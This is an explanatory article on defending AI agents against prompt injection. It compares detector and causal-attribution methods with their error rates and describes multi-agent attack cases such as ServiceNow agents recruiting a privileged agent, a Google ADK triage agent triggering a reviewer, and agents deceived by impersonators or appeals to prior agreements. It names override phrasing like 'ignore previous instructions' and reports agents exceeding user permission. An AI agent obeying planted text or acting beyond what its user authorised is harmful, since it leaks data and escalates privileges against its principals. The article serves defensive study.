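GPT-3.5 had not learned what prompt injection was, and it missed 60% of injections before Shi and colleagues added a definition to its prompt. Very small models did poorly even with help. Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of harmless results when it answered immediately and missed 76% of injections when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1.

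GPT-4.1 can protect an easily hijacked agent that also runs on GPT-4.1, because the two copies have different jobs. The agent has to carry out a task while it reads, whereas the guardrail only has to look for instructions that don't belong. Shi and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1 had memorised the benchmark, and found this unlikely.

The low error rates were measured on four attacks that all used fixed templates, such as an order to ignore previous instructions or a heading that imitated a system message. OpenAI says the most effective attackers have moved beyond such crude attacks, so the error rates may be higher against more sophisticated ones.

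Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor with AgentVigil, a program that generates new attack templates and learns from the ones that succeed. Templates developed against unprotected agents succeeded 70% of the time against those agents and never against agents with PromptArmor. Templates developed directly against PromptArmor succeeded against it 0.34% of the time. However, these were weaker attacks, succeeding only 37% of the time against unprotected agents, and PromptArmor may have left AgentVigil with too few successes to learn much from. The test shows that PromptArmor resists this kind of automated search, but a person who thinks about how the guardrail makes its decision may find attacks that the search did not.

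Even at a low error rate, errors add up over a long task. At a false-positive rate of 0.56%, an agent that reads 100 harmless tool results has about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. After a false alarm, PromptArmor may delete something the agent needs, such as a sentence saying that the supplier can't come on Tuesday.

### Classifiers on internal activations

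PIShield, by Zou and colleagues, also uses a language model, but it examines the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) instead of asking it for an answer. It uses them to detect whether a passage contains an instruction. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell used similar measurements to find out which role a model assigned to a passage.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers, or vector, which it updates using the tokens before it. The vector for the last token can therefore carry information about the whole passage. PIShield takes this vector, h, from one chosen layer and computes

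p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The formula turns the total into a probability p between 0 and 1, and PIShield flags the passage if p is above 0.5. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Training sets only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

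Zou and colleagues developed their detector using 20,000 examples. Half were clean passages from Wikipedia and from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and accompanying texts. For the other half, they inserted Alpaca instructions into clean passages. They trained a separate classifier on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using 80% of the examples. They then kept the layer whose classifier did best on the remaining 20%.

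PIShield averaged a 0.5% false-positive rate and a 1.4% false-negative rate on other datasets. It failed at every layer of the version of Llama that Meta had not trained to follow instructions. This supports Zou and colleagues' explanation that a model trained to follow instructions has to represent internally whether it has received one.

Zou and colleagues also tested attackers with complete access to the language model and the classifier. For 100 examples from each of four datasets, a program repeatedly adjusted the injected text so that the classifier would label the passage clean and the agent's model would still give the response the attacker wanted. After 100 rounds, PIShield still missed no more than 2% on any dataset. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims conflict, because text that the model is more likely to obey also looks more like an instruction internally. This explanation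 is plausible, but testing one search method with one setting can't establish it. Independent researchers have since tested several kinds of detector against stronger attacks, with less encouraging results.

PIShield has a more basic difficulty with office work, where harmless text is full of instructions such as "Please confirm by Tuesday" and "see the attached agenda". Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions in the material it checks. They measured the 0.5% rate largely on material such as exam questions, stories and passages for answering questions. The rate could be much higher in Maria's inbox, since PIShield doesn't check the text against what she asked for.

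### The same detectors in different tests

Shi and colleagues and Zou and colleagues tested some of the same detectors, and their results differ greatly:

| Detector | False positives, Shi and colleagues | False negatives, Shi and colleagues | False positives, Zou and colleagues | False negatives, Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 10.1% | 75.9% |
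| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 33.6% | 10.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0.6% (with GPT-4.1) | 0.1% (with GPT-4.1) | 1.3% | 45.9% |
| PIShield | Not tested | Not tested | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Each team's detector performed best in that team's tests. The tests used different material, so this doesn't mean that either team was unfair. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, DataSentinel made almost no false alarms on short passages but flagged every harmless document in both sets of long documents.

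PromptArmor's results may also depend on the kind of injection. For the long documents, Zou and colleagues inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question. This instruction is on the same subject as the user's request, so a guardrail that checks for a different task may miss it. PromptArmor missed about half of these injections, compared with 12% and 13% of the attacks in two existing collections. An organisation choosing a detector would learn more by testing it on its own email than from either set of averages.

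### Is a good injection as hard to recognise as a lie?

OpenAI doubts that any filter of this kind can be the main defence. It argues that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one is the same problem as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore wants developers to limit the damage a misled agent can do.

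OpenAI's argument starts from the claim that the attacks that matter now look like ordinary messages. OpenAI should know which attacks work on ChatGPT, but it gives only one example and no figures for how common each type is. The example could also be better disguised, since it refers directly to the reader's assistant and states that the assistant is authorized to act, which colleagues seldom do in an email. A guardrail model might well detect this. However, a real personnel department could tell employees that their assistants may use a certain system, so a filter that blocked all such statements would block some genuine messages.

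OpenAI also gives no error rates for the claim that filters miss these attacks. The closest evidence comes from Munirathinam, who generated 50 business documents and put reworded injections in 30 of them. The detector for changes in writing style, which had made no errors on an earlier set of artificial examples, caught none of the 30. Adding handwritten patterns and the detector that compares passages with known attacks raised the total to 22. The reported scores imply two false alarms among the 20 harmless documents. The combined filters therefore gave poor protection, missing about a quarter of the reworded injections, but were far from useless. PromptArmor and PIShield might do better, but their tests were not designed around messages like the one in OpenAI's example.

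Prompt injection is only partly like lying, because a detector often doesn't need to know whether a message is true. If Maria asks her assistant to summarize an email, the assistant has no reason to follow any instruction in it, whether or not the meeting the email mentions took place. A detector can look for an instruction, as PIShield does, or for one that doesn't fit the request, as PromptArmor does.

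But Maria may want her assistant to act on what it reads. Suppose she asks it to deal with the supplier's requests, and an email says that the supplier has a new bank account. A genuine notice and a fraudulent one could have the same wording. Here the detector does have to recognise a lie, and more training on the wording of emails won't solve that problem.

A filter might solve this problem with more context, which is the remaining part of OpenAI's argument. Developers partly control how much context a filter receives. ProtectAI's classifier and PIShield receive only the passage, while PromptArmor can also use the user's request. A company could give a filter the sender's verified address, the user's calendar and a list of the systems the company uses. The filter could then check the list and find that the supposed compliance system in OpenAI's example was not on it, though checking the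 bank account might take a phone call.

The user's request is also part of the context, and a precise request helps. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports OpenAI's advice to give agents specific instructions instead of telling them to take whatever action is needed. Even with a precise request, the text alone isn't enough to determine who is entitled to what, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt proved.

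Filters are still useful because many attackers use known wording, and catching it takes little computation. Handwritten patterns don't even require a model. In tests by Zou and colleagues, ProtectAI's classifier took about 0.01 seconds per passage and PIShield about 0.03, while PromptArmor took about one second.

The agent's own model also provides protection. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knows of are attempts to make the model send private information to someone else, and that most of these fail because safety training causes the model to refuse. To find attacks that still work, OpenAI has trained a model to act as an attacker. According to Nolan, this model tries an injection in simulation, observes how the agent would respond and tries again. It has found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido,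 told Nolan that such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't settle whose instructions an agent should follow. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

A filter and a well-trained model partly duplicate each other, because both are best at stopping crude attacks. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 injections, 900 crude and 100 well disguised, and its model obeys 1% of the crude ones and half of the disguised ones. Without a filter, 59 attacks succeed. Now suppose a filter catches 90% of the crude attacks and 40% of the disguised ones, and within each group is equally likely to catch attacks the model would obey and attacks it would ignore. The filter stops 85% of the injections but reduces the number of successful attacks by only about half, to about 31, nearly all of them disguised.

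## Testing whether outside text caused an action

A well-disguised injection may get past a filter, but it still has to change what the agent does. Three methods published in 2026 test what an action depends on once the agent has proposed it. If Maria's assistant proposes a meeting with the supplier, the proposal should depend mainly on her request. But if the supplier's email caused the assistant to propose forwarding a rival's quotation, removing that email should make the proposal disappear.

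A counterfactual test changes part of what the agent has read and checks whether the agent would still propose the same action. Asking the agent for its reasons would be simpler, but He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AttriGuard* that a hijacked model can make up a justification.

### Removing one piece of text at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each piece of text contributes to an action. Their method runs only when the agent proposes something that could do harm, such as sending a message, writing a file or running code. It treats the user's request and each tool result as separate pieces. For each piece X, it computes

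Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Y is the proposed action, C is everything the agent has read, and P(Y | C) is the probability that a language model gives to Y after reading C. CausalArmor then divides Δ_X by the number of tokens in Y to get the influence per token, I_X. It flags a piece of outside text S if

I_S > I_U − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is a margin that the operator sets. At the default, τ = 0, CausalArmor flags any piece with more influence than the request. A higher τ makes it flag more, including pieces with somewhat less influence than the request. With a negative τ, a piece has to exceed the request by that margin.

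Suppose that, while arranging Maria's meeting, the assistant proposes to forward the quotation in a tool call of 10 tokens. These numbers are invented:

| What the model reads | Log probability of the action | Fall | Fall per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −2.0 | – | – |
| Everything except Maria's request | −3.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Everything except the supplier's email | −12.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
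| Everything except her calendar | −2.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

With natural logarithms, the action initially has a probability of about 14%. Removing Maria's request lowers it to 5%, and removing the email lowers it to 0.0006%. At τ = 0, the threshold is 0.10, so CausalArmor flags the email, whose value is 1.00, but not the calendar. At τ = 0.09, the threshold drops to 0.01 and it flags both. At τ = −1, the threshold is 1.10 and it flags neither.

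When CausalArmor flags text, a second model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep facts, and the agent chooses its action again. CausalArmor also hides any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, since the agent may already have accepted the attacker's claims. When this reasoning was left visible, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities that the formula needs, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, computes them instead. This works only if the same text influences both models similarly. Kim and colleagues advise operators to keep the choice of this smaller model secret or change it occasionally, because an attacker could otherwise practise against it.

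CausalArmor was tested on AgentDojo with three attack templates and agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. At most 0.62% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2–32% without a defence. PromptArmor was about as secure in the same tests, but it made harmless tasks take 1.8–2.4 times as long, compared with 1.2–1.3 times for CausalArmor. With CausalArmor, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 89% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 93% to 87% for Gemini 3 Pro, but rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

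A harder test used DoomArena, where a language model plays an attacker who reads a shop agent's conversation with a customer and rewrites the product catalogue to fit it. This attacker succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended agent on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.7% of the time against one protected by CausalArmor. With CausalArmor, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 74% to 71%. However, this attacker adapted only to the conversation, and one who adapted to the formula would be harder to stop.

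Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds:

T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps in the task and M is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action to any harmful one once the flagged text is removed, and γ measures how much the rewritten text adds to that preference. With invented values of 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.23%. The derivation assumes that rewriting has made the text harmless. If CausalArmor fails to flag an injection, it does not rewrite it, so the limit does not apply.

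### Running the agent again on weakened text

AttriGuard, the method developed by He and colleagues, keeps all the outside text but weakens its power to direct the agent:

1. The agent reads the original tool results and proposes a tool call.
2. A helper model rewrites the results. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so that "Send the file" might become "The text mentions sending a file". The strictest setting also removes reasons for acting.
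3. The agent's model reads the rewritten results, together with the unchanged record of its own past actions, and proposes its next call.
4. If the new proposal doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the tool and arguments match, the call goes ahead. If only the tool matches, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

The rewriting should preserve dates and names, so Maria's assistant would still propose the meeting. AttriGuard keeps the past actions fixed because two runs of the same agent can differ for harmless reasons. It uses the rewritten text only for checking, since rewriting can lose details. When the agent worked from rewritten text alone, it completed 62% of harmless tasks instead of 71%.

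He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four attack templates and four models, and reported an attack success rate of 0%. Without a defence, the average rate was 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% for Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 58% to 67% for Gemini and fell from 60% to 54% for Llama. Most of Llama's difficulty was with travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls, each of which has to pass the test. Runs took about three times as long and, on Llama, used twice as many tokens.

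AttriGuard's results were much weaker on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where the average attack success rate fell from 52% to 17% with Gemini but only from 44% to 38% with Llama. He and colleagues explain that in many of the benchmark's cases the user directly requests the sensitive action, which AttriGuard is meant to allow. This is reasonable, but they don't report how many of the attacks that still succeeded were cases of this kind.

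In their adaptive test, a program that had a description of AttriGuard and could see which calls it blocked rewrote each attack up to 200 times. With AttriGuard on its strictest setting, the attacks succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama. Allowing 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes. The same program beat PromptArmor in 18 of the 61 cases with Gemini and 25 with Llama, far more often than AgentVigil did in tests by PromptArmor's developers.

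### Comparing four replays

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies both the user's request and the outside material. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry pauses before the agent acts and replays the decision four times without running any tools. Two replays keep the user's request, and two replace it with a probe, a question about whether any words in the material are meant to control the agent and, if so, which words and towards what action. AgentSentry removes those words to make a cleaned version. In each pair, one replay uses the original material and the other uses the cleaned version.

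In one AgentDojo task, a user asked the agent to schedule a lunch, and an existing calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's email to an attacker. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and then creating the event. Both proposals survived the cleaning, so AgentSentry let them through. On the next step, the agent proposed reading the user's unread email:

| | Original material | Cleaned material |
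|---|---|---|
| User's request | The agent proposes reading the email | This proposal disappears |
| Probe | The model reports an action that the hidden instruction would lead to | This action disappears |

AgentSentry scores each row by taking how often the action appears with the original material and subtracting how often it appears with the cleaned material. In the published tests it ran each replay once, so both scores here are 1 − 0 = 1. It raises an alarm when both scores are above zero. It raised none on the two earlier steps because the top row scored 1 − 1 = 0. After the alarm, the agent continued from the cleaned text and scheduled the lunch without touching the email.

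AgentSentry also raises an alarm if the agent proposes a harmful action that the probe found within the previous three steps, or if the scores trend towards the outside material or away from the user's request over three steps. Steps where the test doesn't apply count as zero, so probe scores of 0, 0 and 1 are enough to raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the proposed action does not depend on the injection. In their example, the agent was correctly about to look up hotel reviews in London. Such an alarm shows that the material contains controlling text, which a filter also detects, but does not show what caused the action.

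With AgentSentry, none of the 949 AgentDojo attacks on each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.39% per model. AgentSentry intervened in 2–5% of harmless tasks. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 78% to 76% with GPT-4o and from 86% to 80% with Qwen3-Max, but rose from 72% to 75% with GPT-3.5-turbo. On Qwen3-Max, harmless tasks took 2.2 times as long and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

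For their adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues designed 36 attacks against particular parts of AgentSentry. Only 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. With so few cases, the true success rate of such attacks against AgentSentry could be anywhere from 1% to 33%.

They also ran the other two methods on AgentDojo, with considerably worse results than the developers had reported:

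| Method | Attack success rate, developers' tests | Average attack success rate, Zhang and colleagues | Harmless tasks interrupted, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 0–0.6% | 12–13% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 1.5–7.3% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 0% | 2–5% |

As with the filters, each method did best when its own developers tested it. The teams used different models, and AttriGuard's developers left out some cases they considered outside its purpose. Differences in code may matter too. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found no released code for the part of CausalArmor they wanted to study, so they had to reconstruct it from the description.

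### When the task needs outside information

An action can depend heavily on outside text and still be what the user wants. In an example from Ahad and colleagues, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and the agent has to look up her account number. The transfer depends on that number, but the user chose to send the money to Alice.

The researchers built 24 pairs of cases in which the action and the user's permission stayed the same. In one version of each pair, the user supplied a necessary value, and in the other, a legitimate tool did. They scored both versions with their reconstruction of CausalArmor's formula. Getting the value from the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with both scoring models. At τ = 0, the change of source could turn a correct decision to allow the action into a false alarm in 20 pairs with one model and 18 with the other.

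When Ahad and colleagues changed an authorised action to an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to somebody else, the action scored as more suspicious on average. But the harmless change of source moved the score even further on average. With a threshold that produced no false alarms, the formula detected only 25% of unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 38% with the other.

We can't assume here that the user's request has more influence than outside text on every action the user has authorised. The request may have more influence when Maria names the day and the supplier's address herself. If the assistant has to find both in an email, the email could easily have more influence than her request.

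AttriGuard is designed to let outside text supply facts, but it had trouble with these cases too. It blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases were built to be difficult, so these rates don't represent ordinary use.

Ahad and colleagues also followed complete runs on 14 more natural tasks, where AttriGuard did better. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24% of runs without AttriGuard and 3% with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised proposal, the agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of 13 runs. After it blocked an authorised one, the user didn't get the intended result in any of the nine runs. For long tasks, He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it, which would avoid some of these losses but give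 the user more alarms to review.

### When the user hands over the decision

Sometimes the user wants outside text to choose the action. He et al. give the example of a request to complete the to-do list in a file. An attacker who can edit the file can add any task to the list without disguising it. They consider such cases outside AttriGuard's purpose. They excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either because the user had delegated the decision in this way or because the attack involved no tool call.

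Leaving these cases out makes the results look better, because attacks on open-ended requests are especially likely to succeed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside text. With an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when outside text determined the action, compared with 64% and 43% for two groups of more specific requests. The paper didn't test the three causal methods, but open-ended requests should be hard for them, because the methods assume that the user's request determines the action and outside text only fills in details.

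Delegation to outside text is usually partial. He et al. describe a user who asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English or Bob if it isn't. The user has allowed the page to determine which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol would require some further influence, which a causal test could detect.

In one case from Kim and colleagues, a user told the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice. The notice announced a rent increase, and an attacker had added an instruction to send money elsewhere. CausalArmor removed the injected instruction, and the agent then looked up the scheduled rent payment. The model that rewrote the notice separated the landlord's words from the attacker's by judging which content belonged to the task. The influence score could not have separated them, because it treats each tool result as one piece.

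*On Task, Off Track*, a 2026 benchmark paper, proposes the rule that outside content may guide a task, but instructions in it cannot authorise the agent to depart from what the user asked. The rule works for the landlord's notice, where sending money to a stranger is a departure. It doesn't help when the user has said to do everything on a list, because then nothing on the list is a departure. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports the same problem with a method for marking text as data. When a developer told the model to follow the steps in a document, the model carried them out with the developer's authority despite the marking. Here too, a detector would need to know who wrote the text, for example from a provenance record.

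### When the attacker's aim fits the task

All the successful adaptive attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent gathering information might visit a site without being told to, so it could still make the visit after the outside text was rewritten. AttriGuard assumes that an attacker has to make the agent do something it would not otherwise do. That assumption fails when the attacker wants an action that could pass as part of the task.

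An attacker can also add to the user's task while leaving the original task intact. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a user asks the agent to send a report to a supervisor, and an injection makes the agent send it to the attacker as well. The supervisor gets the report, so nothing seems to have gone wrong. AgentSentry compares all the arguments of a tool call, so it could detect the extra address. With AttriGuard, detection would depend on the model that judges mismatched arguments.

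False facts are even harder to detect. Both attacks that got past AgentSentry in the adaptive test supplied a wrong recipient as if it were ordinary information. The probe looks for wording meant to control the agent and found none, so AgentSentry had nothing to remove and all the replays used the same material. The method assumes that an attack contains an instruction, and these attacks did not. That assumption would also fail for the fraudulent notice of the supplier's new bank account, and no replay can show whether an account number is genuine.

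### When the influence is spread out

Removing one piece at a time works best when one piece is decisive. If two emails both support an action, removing either leaves the other in place, so each may appear to have little influence. Kim and colleagues recognise that an attacker could spread influence across several pieces so that none stands out, but think this would be difficult in practice. In the attacks they examined, the harmful action depended on one passage, even when the preparation was spread over several steps. They suggest that future versions could measure the influence of groups of pieces, which would require more computation.

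Zhang and colleagues tested this with 96 longer attacks. Some injections took effect only after a delay, some passed through the agent's memory, and some built up from several sources. Of the 96 attacks, 37 succeeded against CausalArmor, 71 against AttriGuard, and 11 against AgentSentry. So defenders cannot count on there being a single decisive passage in long tasks. AttriGuard rewrites all the outside text at once, so it should not miss an action because two emails both support it. Its weakness is that it judges each call separately.

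In half of the 96 attacks, the agent read more material than the user had asked for and then sent it in an email the user had requested. The final call used the right tool and recipient, so checking that call alone revealed little. AgentSentry's trend test reduced the number of these 48 attacks that succeeded from 43 to 7. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks of the same length, roughly twice its rate on shorter harmless tasks.

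## Agents deceiving other agents, and detecting it

The causal tests look for the influence of outside text within a single agent. When agents work together, the text can reach one agent and take effect through another. Suppose Maria's assistant can ask the facilities agent to book rooms and issue visitor passes. If the supplier's email leads the assistant to request a pass for a stranger, the assistant has only sent a routine message to another agent. The facilities agent receives an ordinary request from an assistant it often works with, and never sees the email. This is a second-order injection, and the agent that carries it out usually has more permissions than the one that read the planted text.

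### Three questions about a request

Before issuing the pass, the facilities agent would need to know who sent the request, whether the sender may make it, and whether someone has misled the sender. Authentication establishes only who sent it. If the assistant signs its messages with a secret key, the signature on this request will be valid because the assistant did send it. A list of permissions shows whether the sender may make the request, and this one is allowed if Maria may issue passes to her visitors. Neither check reveals that the stranger's name came from the supplier.

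*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) similarly separates identity, evidence and permission. A sender can be who it claims to be and still lack evidence for its claims and permission for the action it requests. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on an agent's authority don't establish whether the agent is doing its assigned task faithfully.

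### ServiceNow's helpful agents

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task that one of them can't complete alone. In November 2025, The Hacker News reported that AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, had used this feature to carry out a second-order injection.

In AppOmni's test, the attacker was an ordinary user who could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's. The attacker planted an instruction in the description of a new ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to work on the ticket, the agent read the instruction and recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied text into the attacker's ticket from a ticket the attacker wasn't allowed to read.

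Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the task, unless an organisation configures them differently. The access rules kept the attacker out of the other ticket, but they allowed the copying because the agent was running with the administrator's rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

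Three default settings made the recruitment possible:

- The language models that customers could choose for the agents both supported discovery, the feature that lets agents find one another.
- Agents published to the same channel, such as a chat assistant, automatically joined the same team.
- Each newly published agent was discoverable by the others on its team.

Someone who publishes a ticket reader and a record editor to the same channel has therefore connected them, perhaps without knowing it.

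ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk. Aaron Costello, the researcher who found the problem, also said that "it isn't a bug in the AI", and pointed to the default settings. As with Hardy's compiler, every part worked as its designers intended. But documentation protects only customers who read it and change their settings, whereas safer defaults would also protect those who don't.

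AppOmni advises customers to put agents in small teams with a single purpose, and to have a person approve each use of a powerful tool. It suggests detecting attacks by comparing the original task with the tools that all the agents used. For example, agents asked to categorise one ticket have no reason to copy text from another. This comparison is close to Ji and colleagues' definition of escalation, applied to a whole chain of agents. It works well for a task this narrow, but a request to "sort out the backlog" could justify almost any change to a ticket. AppOmni sells a monitoring product that makes such comparisons, but the company gives no error rates.

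The comparison also depends on linking the two agents' logs. On its own, the second agent's log would show an administrator's agent reading one record and updating another, as it was built to do.

### A comment from a trusted account

Google's Agent Development Kit is a set of tools for building agents, and its Python version is in a public GitHub repository. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report from the company Pillar Security, describes how one of the repository's own agents could trigger another.

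A triage agent read pull requests from the public and could comment on and label them. A second agent, with more authority, reviewed code and carried out requests. This agent started only when someone with a trusted role in the project posted a comment that mentioned it by name. The triage agent posted its comments through a user account with the trusted role of collaborator, so an outsider who could control the wording of its comment could start the second agent and give it instructions.

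Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the set-up. The triage agent ignored the planted text at first, but passed it on after Lisichkin rewrote it to resemble a routine step in the project's procedure. The comment then started the privileged agent. Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system, although Lisichkin tested the link between the two agents in the copy. The production system did have the weakness, and another researcher had already made its triage agent post text of their choosing.

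The privileged agent's token could edit other people's comments and submit approving reviews. An attacker with the token could have made it look as though a maintainer had requested a review of malicious code and the review had found nothing wrong. Google decided that the report didn't qualify for a payment because the token couldn't merge code, so an attacker would still have had to fool a maintainer into merging it. Google did credit Pillar and make the repository more secure.

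On the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, the project added two more agents with the same weakness between them. One analysed issues from the public, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account posted a command. The first agent again posted from the collaborator account, so planted text could lead it to post the command. This time, the second agent ran alongside a long-lived token for that account and a key to Google's cloud services. The project had removed both agents by early July 2026. Google said that an attacker's changes would still have had to pass a further internal review before the code was published.

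The same flaw returned within days, which suggests that it is easy to introduce. An agent that greets newcomers is reasonable, and so is one that only trusted people can start. People notice the problem only when they check what the first agent's account can trigger.

Authentication worked in both versions, since the comment came from the collaborator account. The permission check also worked, in the narrow sense that collaborators were allowed to start the privileged agent. But it treated the account's rank as a sign that a maintainer had made the request, when any stranger could have written the text. Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own accounts with few rights, and letting one agent start a more privileged one only through a control that planted text can't imitate. An alarm would also be simple to build, because the triage agent had no reason to start the reviewer and a rule could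 report every time it did.

### Refusing without being able to check

An agent can also suspect deception but have no good way to check. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying out and attacking agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own computers. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner, Andy.

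One of the researchers emailed both agents, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over his email and chat accounts. The researcher asked the agents to stop listening to the impostor, and both refused. To confirm their decision, they messaged Andy's chat account, and the person using it replied that he was still Andy. The reply was true, but it didn't verify his identity, because an impostor would have given the same answer.

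The agents then compared notes, and one wrongly described the other's refusal as "good redundancy". Two agents that each have a 10% chance of being wrong will both be wrong 1% of the time if they judge from independent evidence, but 10% of the time if they rely on the same chat account, because they will then be right or wrong together.

The researcher offered other proof, including a photograph, and the agents rejected it because the researcher controlled it. That was sensible, but it would also have prevented a genuine owner from regaining access. The agents needed a way to verify the owner that neither side controlled, such as contacting a third person whom Andy had named in advance. Shapira and colleagues found that agents often have no access to anyone outside the platforms involved.

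They trace this partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, whom else it deals with and what it owes each of them. The agents learned who their owner was from text in their prompts, which they couldn't verify. In another case study, someone impersonated an owner by exploiting a gap between two communication channels.

Sharing information worked better when the agents had different evidence. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug recognised the request. Although nobody had told the agents to exchange warnings, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. Mira then decided to refuse such requests from the researcher.

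Some attempts to turn an agent against others failed. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a request to pass on harmful instructions, including versions with made-up labels meant to convey special authority. These are individual cases from an exploratory study, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### An old agreement as a reason to do more

Boots measured how a deceptive agent's wording affects another agent. In the experiments, a coordinator agent worked with other agents to prepare a short brief about an event or a resource. The user wanted the brief but hadn't approved its release. A hostile agent, using its true identity, asked the coordinator to release it anyway. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

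In 60 pairs of cases, the coordinator had earlier agreed to prepare the brief and have it checked. In one case of each pair, the hostile agent asked the coordinator to consider the release on its merits. In the other, the hostile agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead. The coordinator requested the unauthorised release in 26 cases (43.3%) without this appeal and in 58 (96.7%) with it. No pair showed the opposite effect. The coordinator's final judgement of the facts was correct every time, so its only errors were about permission.

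A claim to be in charge made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence that the model resists such claims. In the permission test, the coordinator requested the unauthorised action in all 60 cases even without the claim, so the claim could not have increased the rate.

Boots then tried two ways of helping the coordinator, using 80 attacks for each:

| What the coordinator received | Attacks that led to an unauthorised request |
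|---|---|
| The sender's verified identity | 47.5% |
| The identity and a history of where the report's claims came from | 76.25% |
| The identity, checks on the evidence, and instructions to check the limits of the user's permission | 15% |

The history made matters worse. Boots doesn't establish why, but a documented origin may have made the whole message seem more official, including the unapproved part. Provenance could still be useful. In this experiment, the model was only given the history to interpret, whereas a program could use the same record to enforce a rule.

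With the checks and instructions, the coordinator still completed all 80 harmless tasks, 40 of which required it to request an approved release. Boots didn't test the parts of this defence separately, so it isn't clear which helped. A program outside the model compared every request with the user's actual permissions and blocked all the unauthorised ones. Such a program can check whether an action is allowed without relying on the model's judgement, as long as someone has written the permissions down. Larger models may resist the appeal better, and the exact percentages come from only two invented tasks.

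### Honest messengers and harmless-looking requests

An agent may also pass on a falsehood without intending to deceive. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings between a professor and students. In one set-up, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while in the other, one ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

The models refused when asked directly to lie. But if a person told an agent as fact that somebody's other appointment had been cancelled, the agent would pass this on. In the set-up that used only GPT-5.4, the receiving agent changed the calendar in every run. In the set-up that included Claude, the receiving agent did so in 20–30% of runs, but Chugh and colleagues had refined the attack on the GPT-5.4 set-up, so the comparison favours the one with Claude. Some agents changed the calendar even after noting that nobody had verified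 the cancellation.

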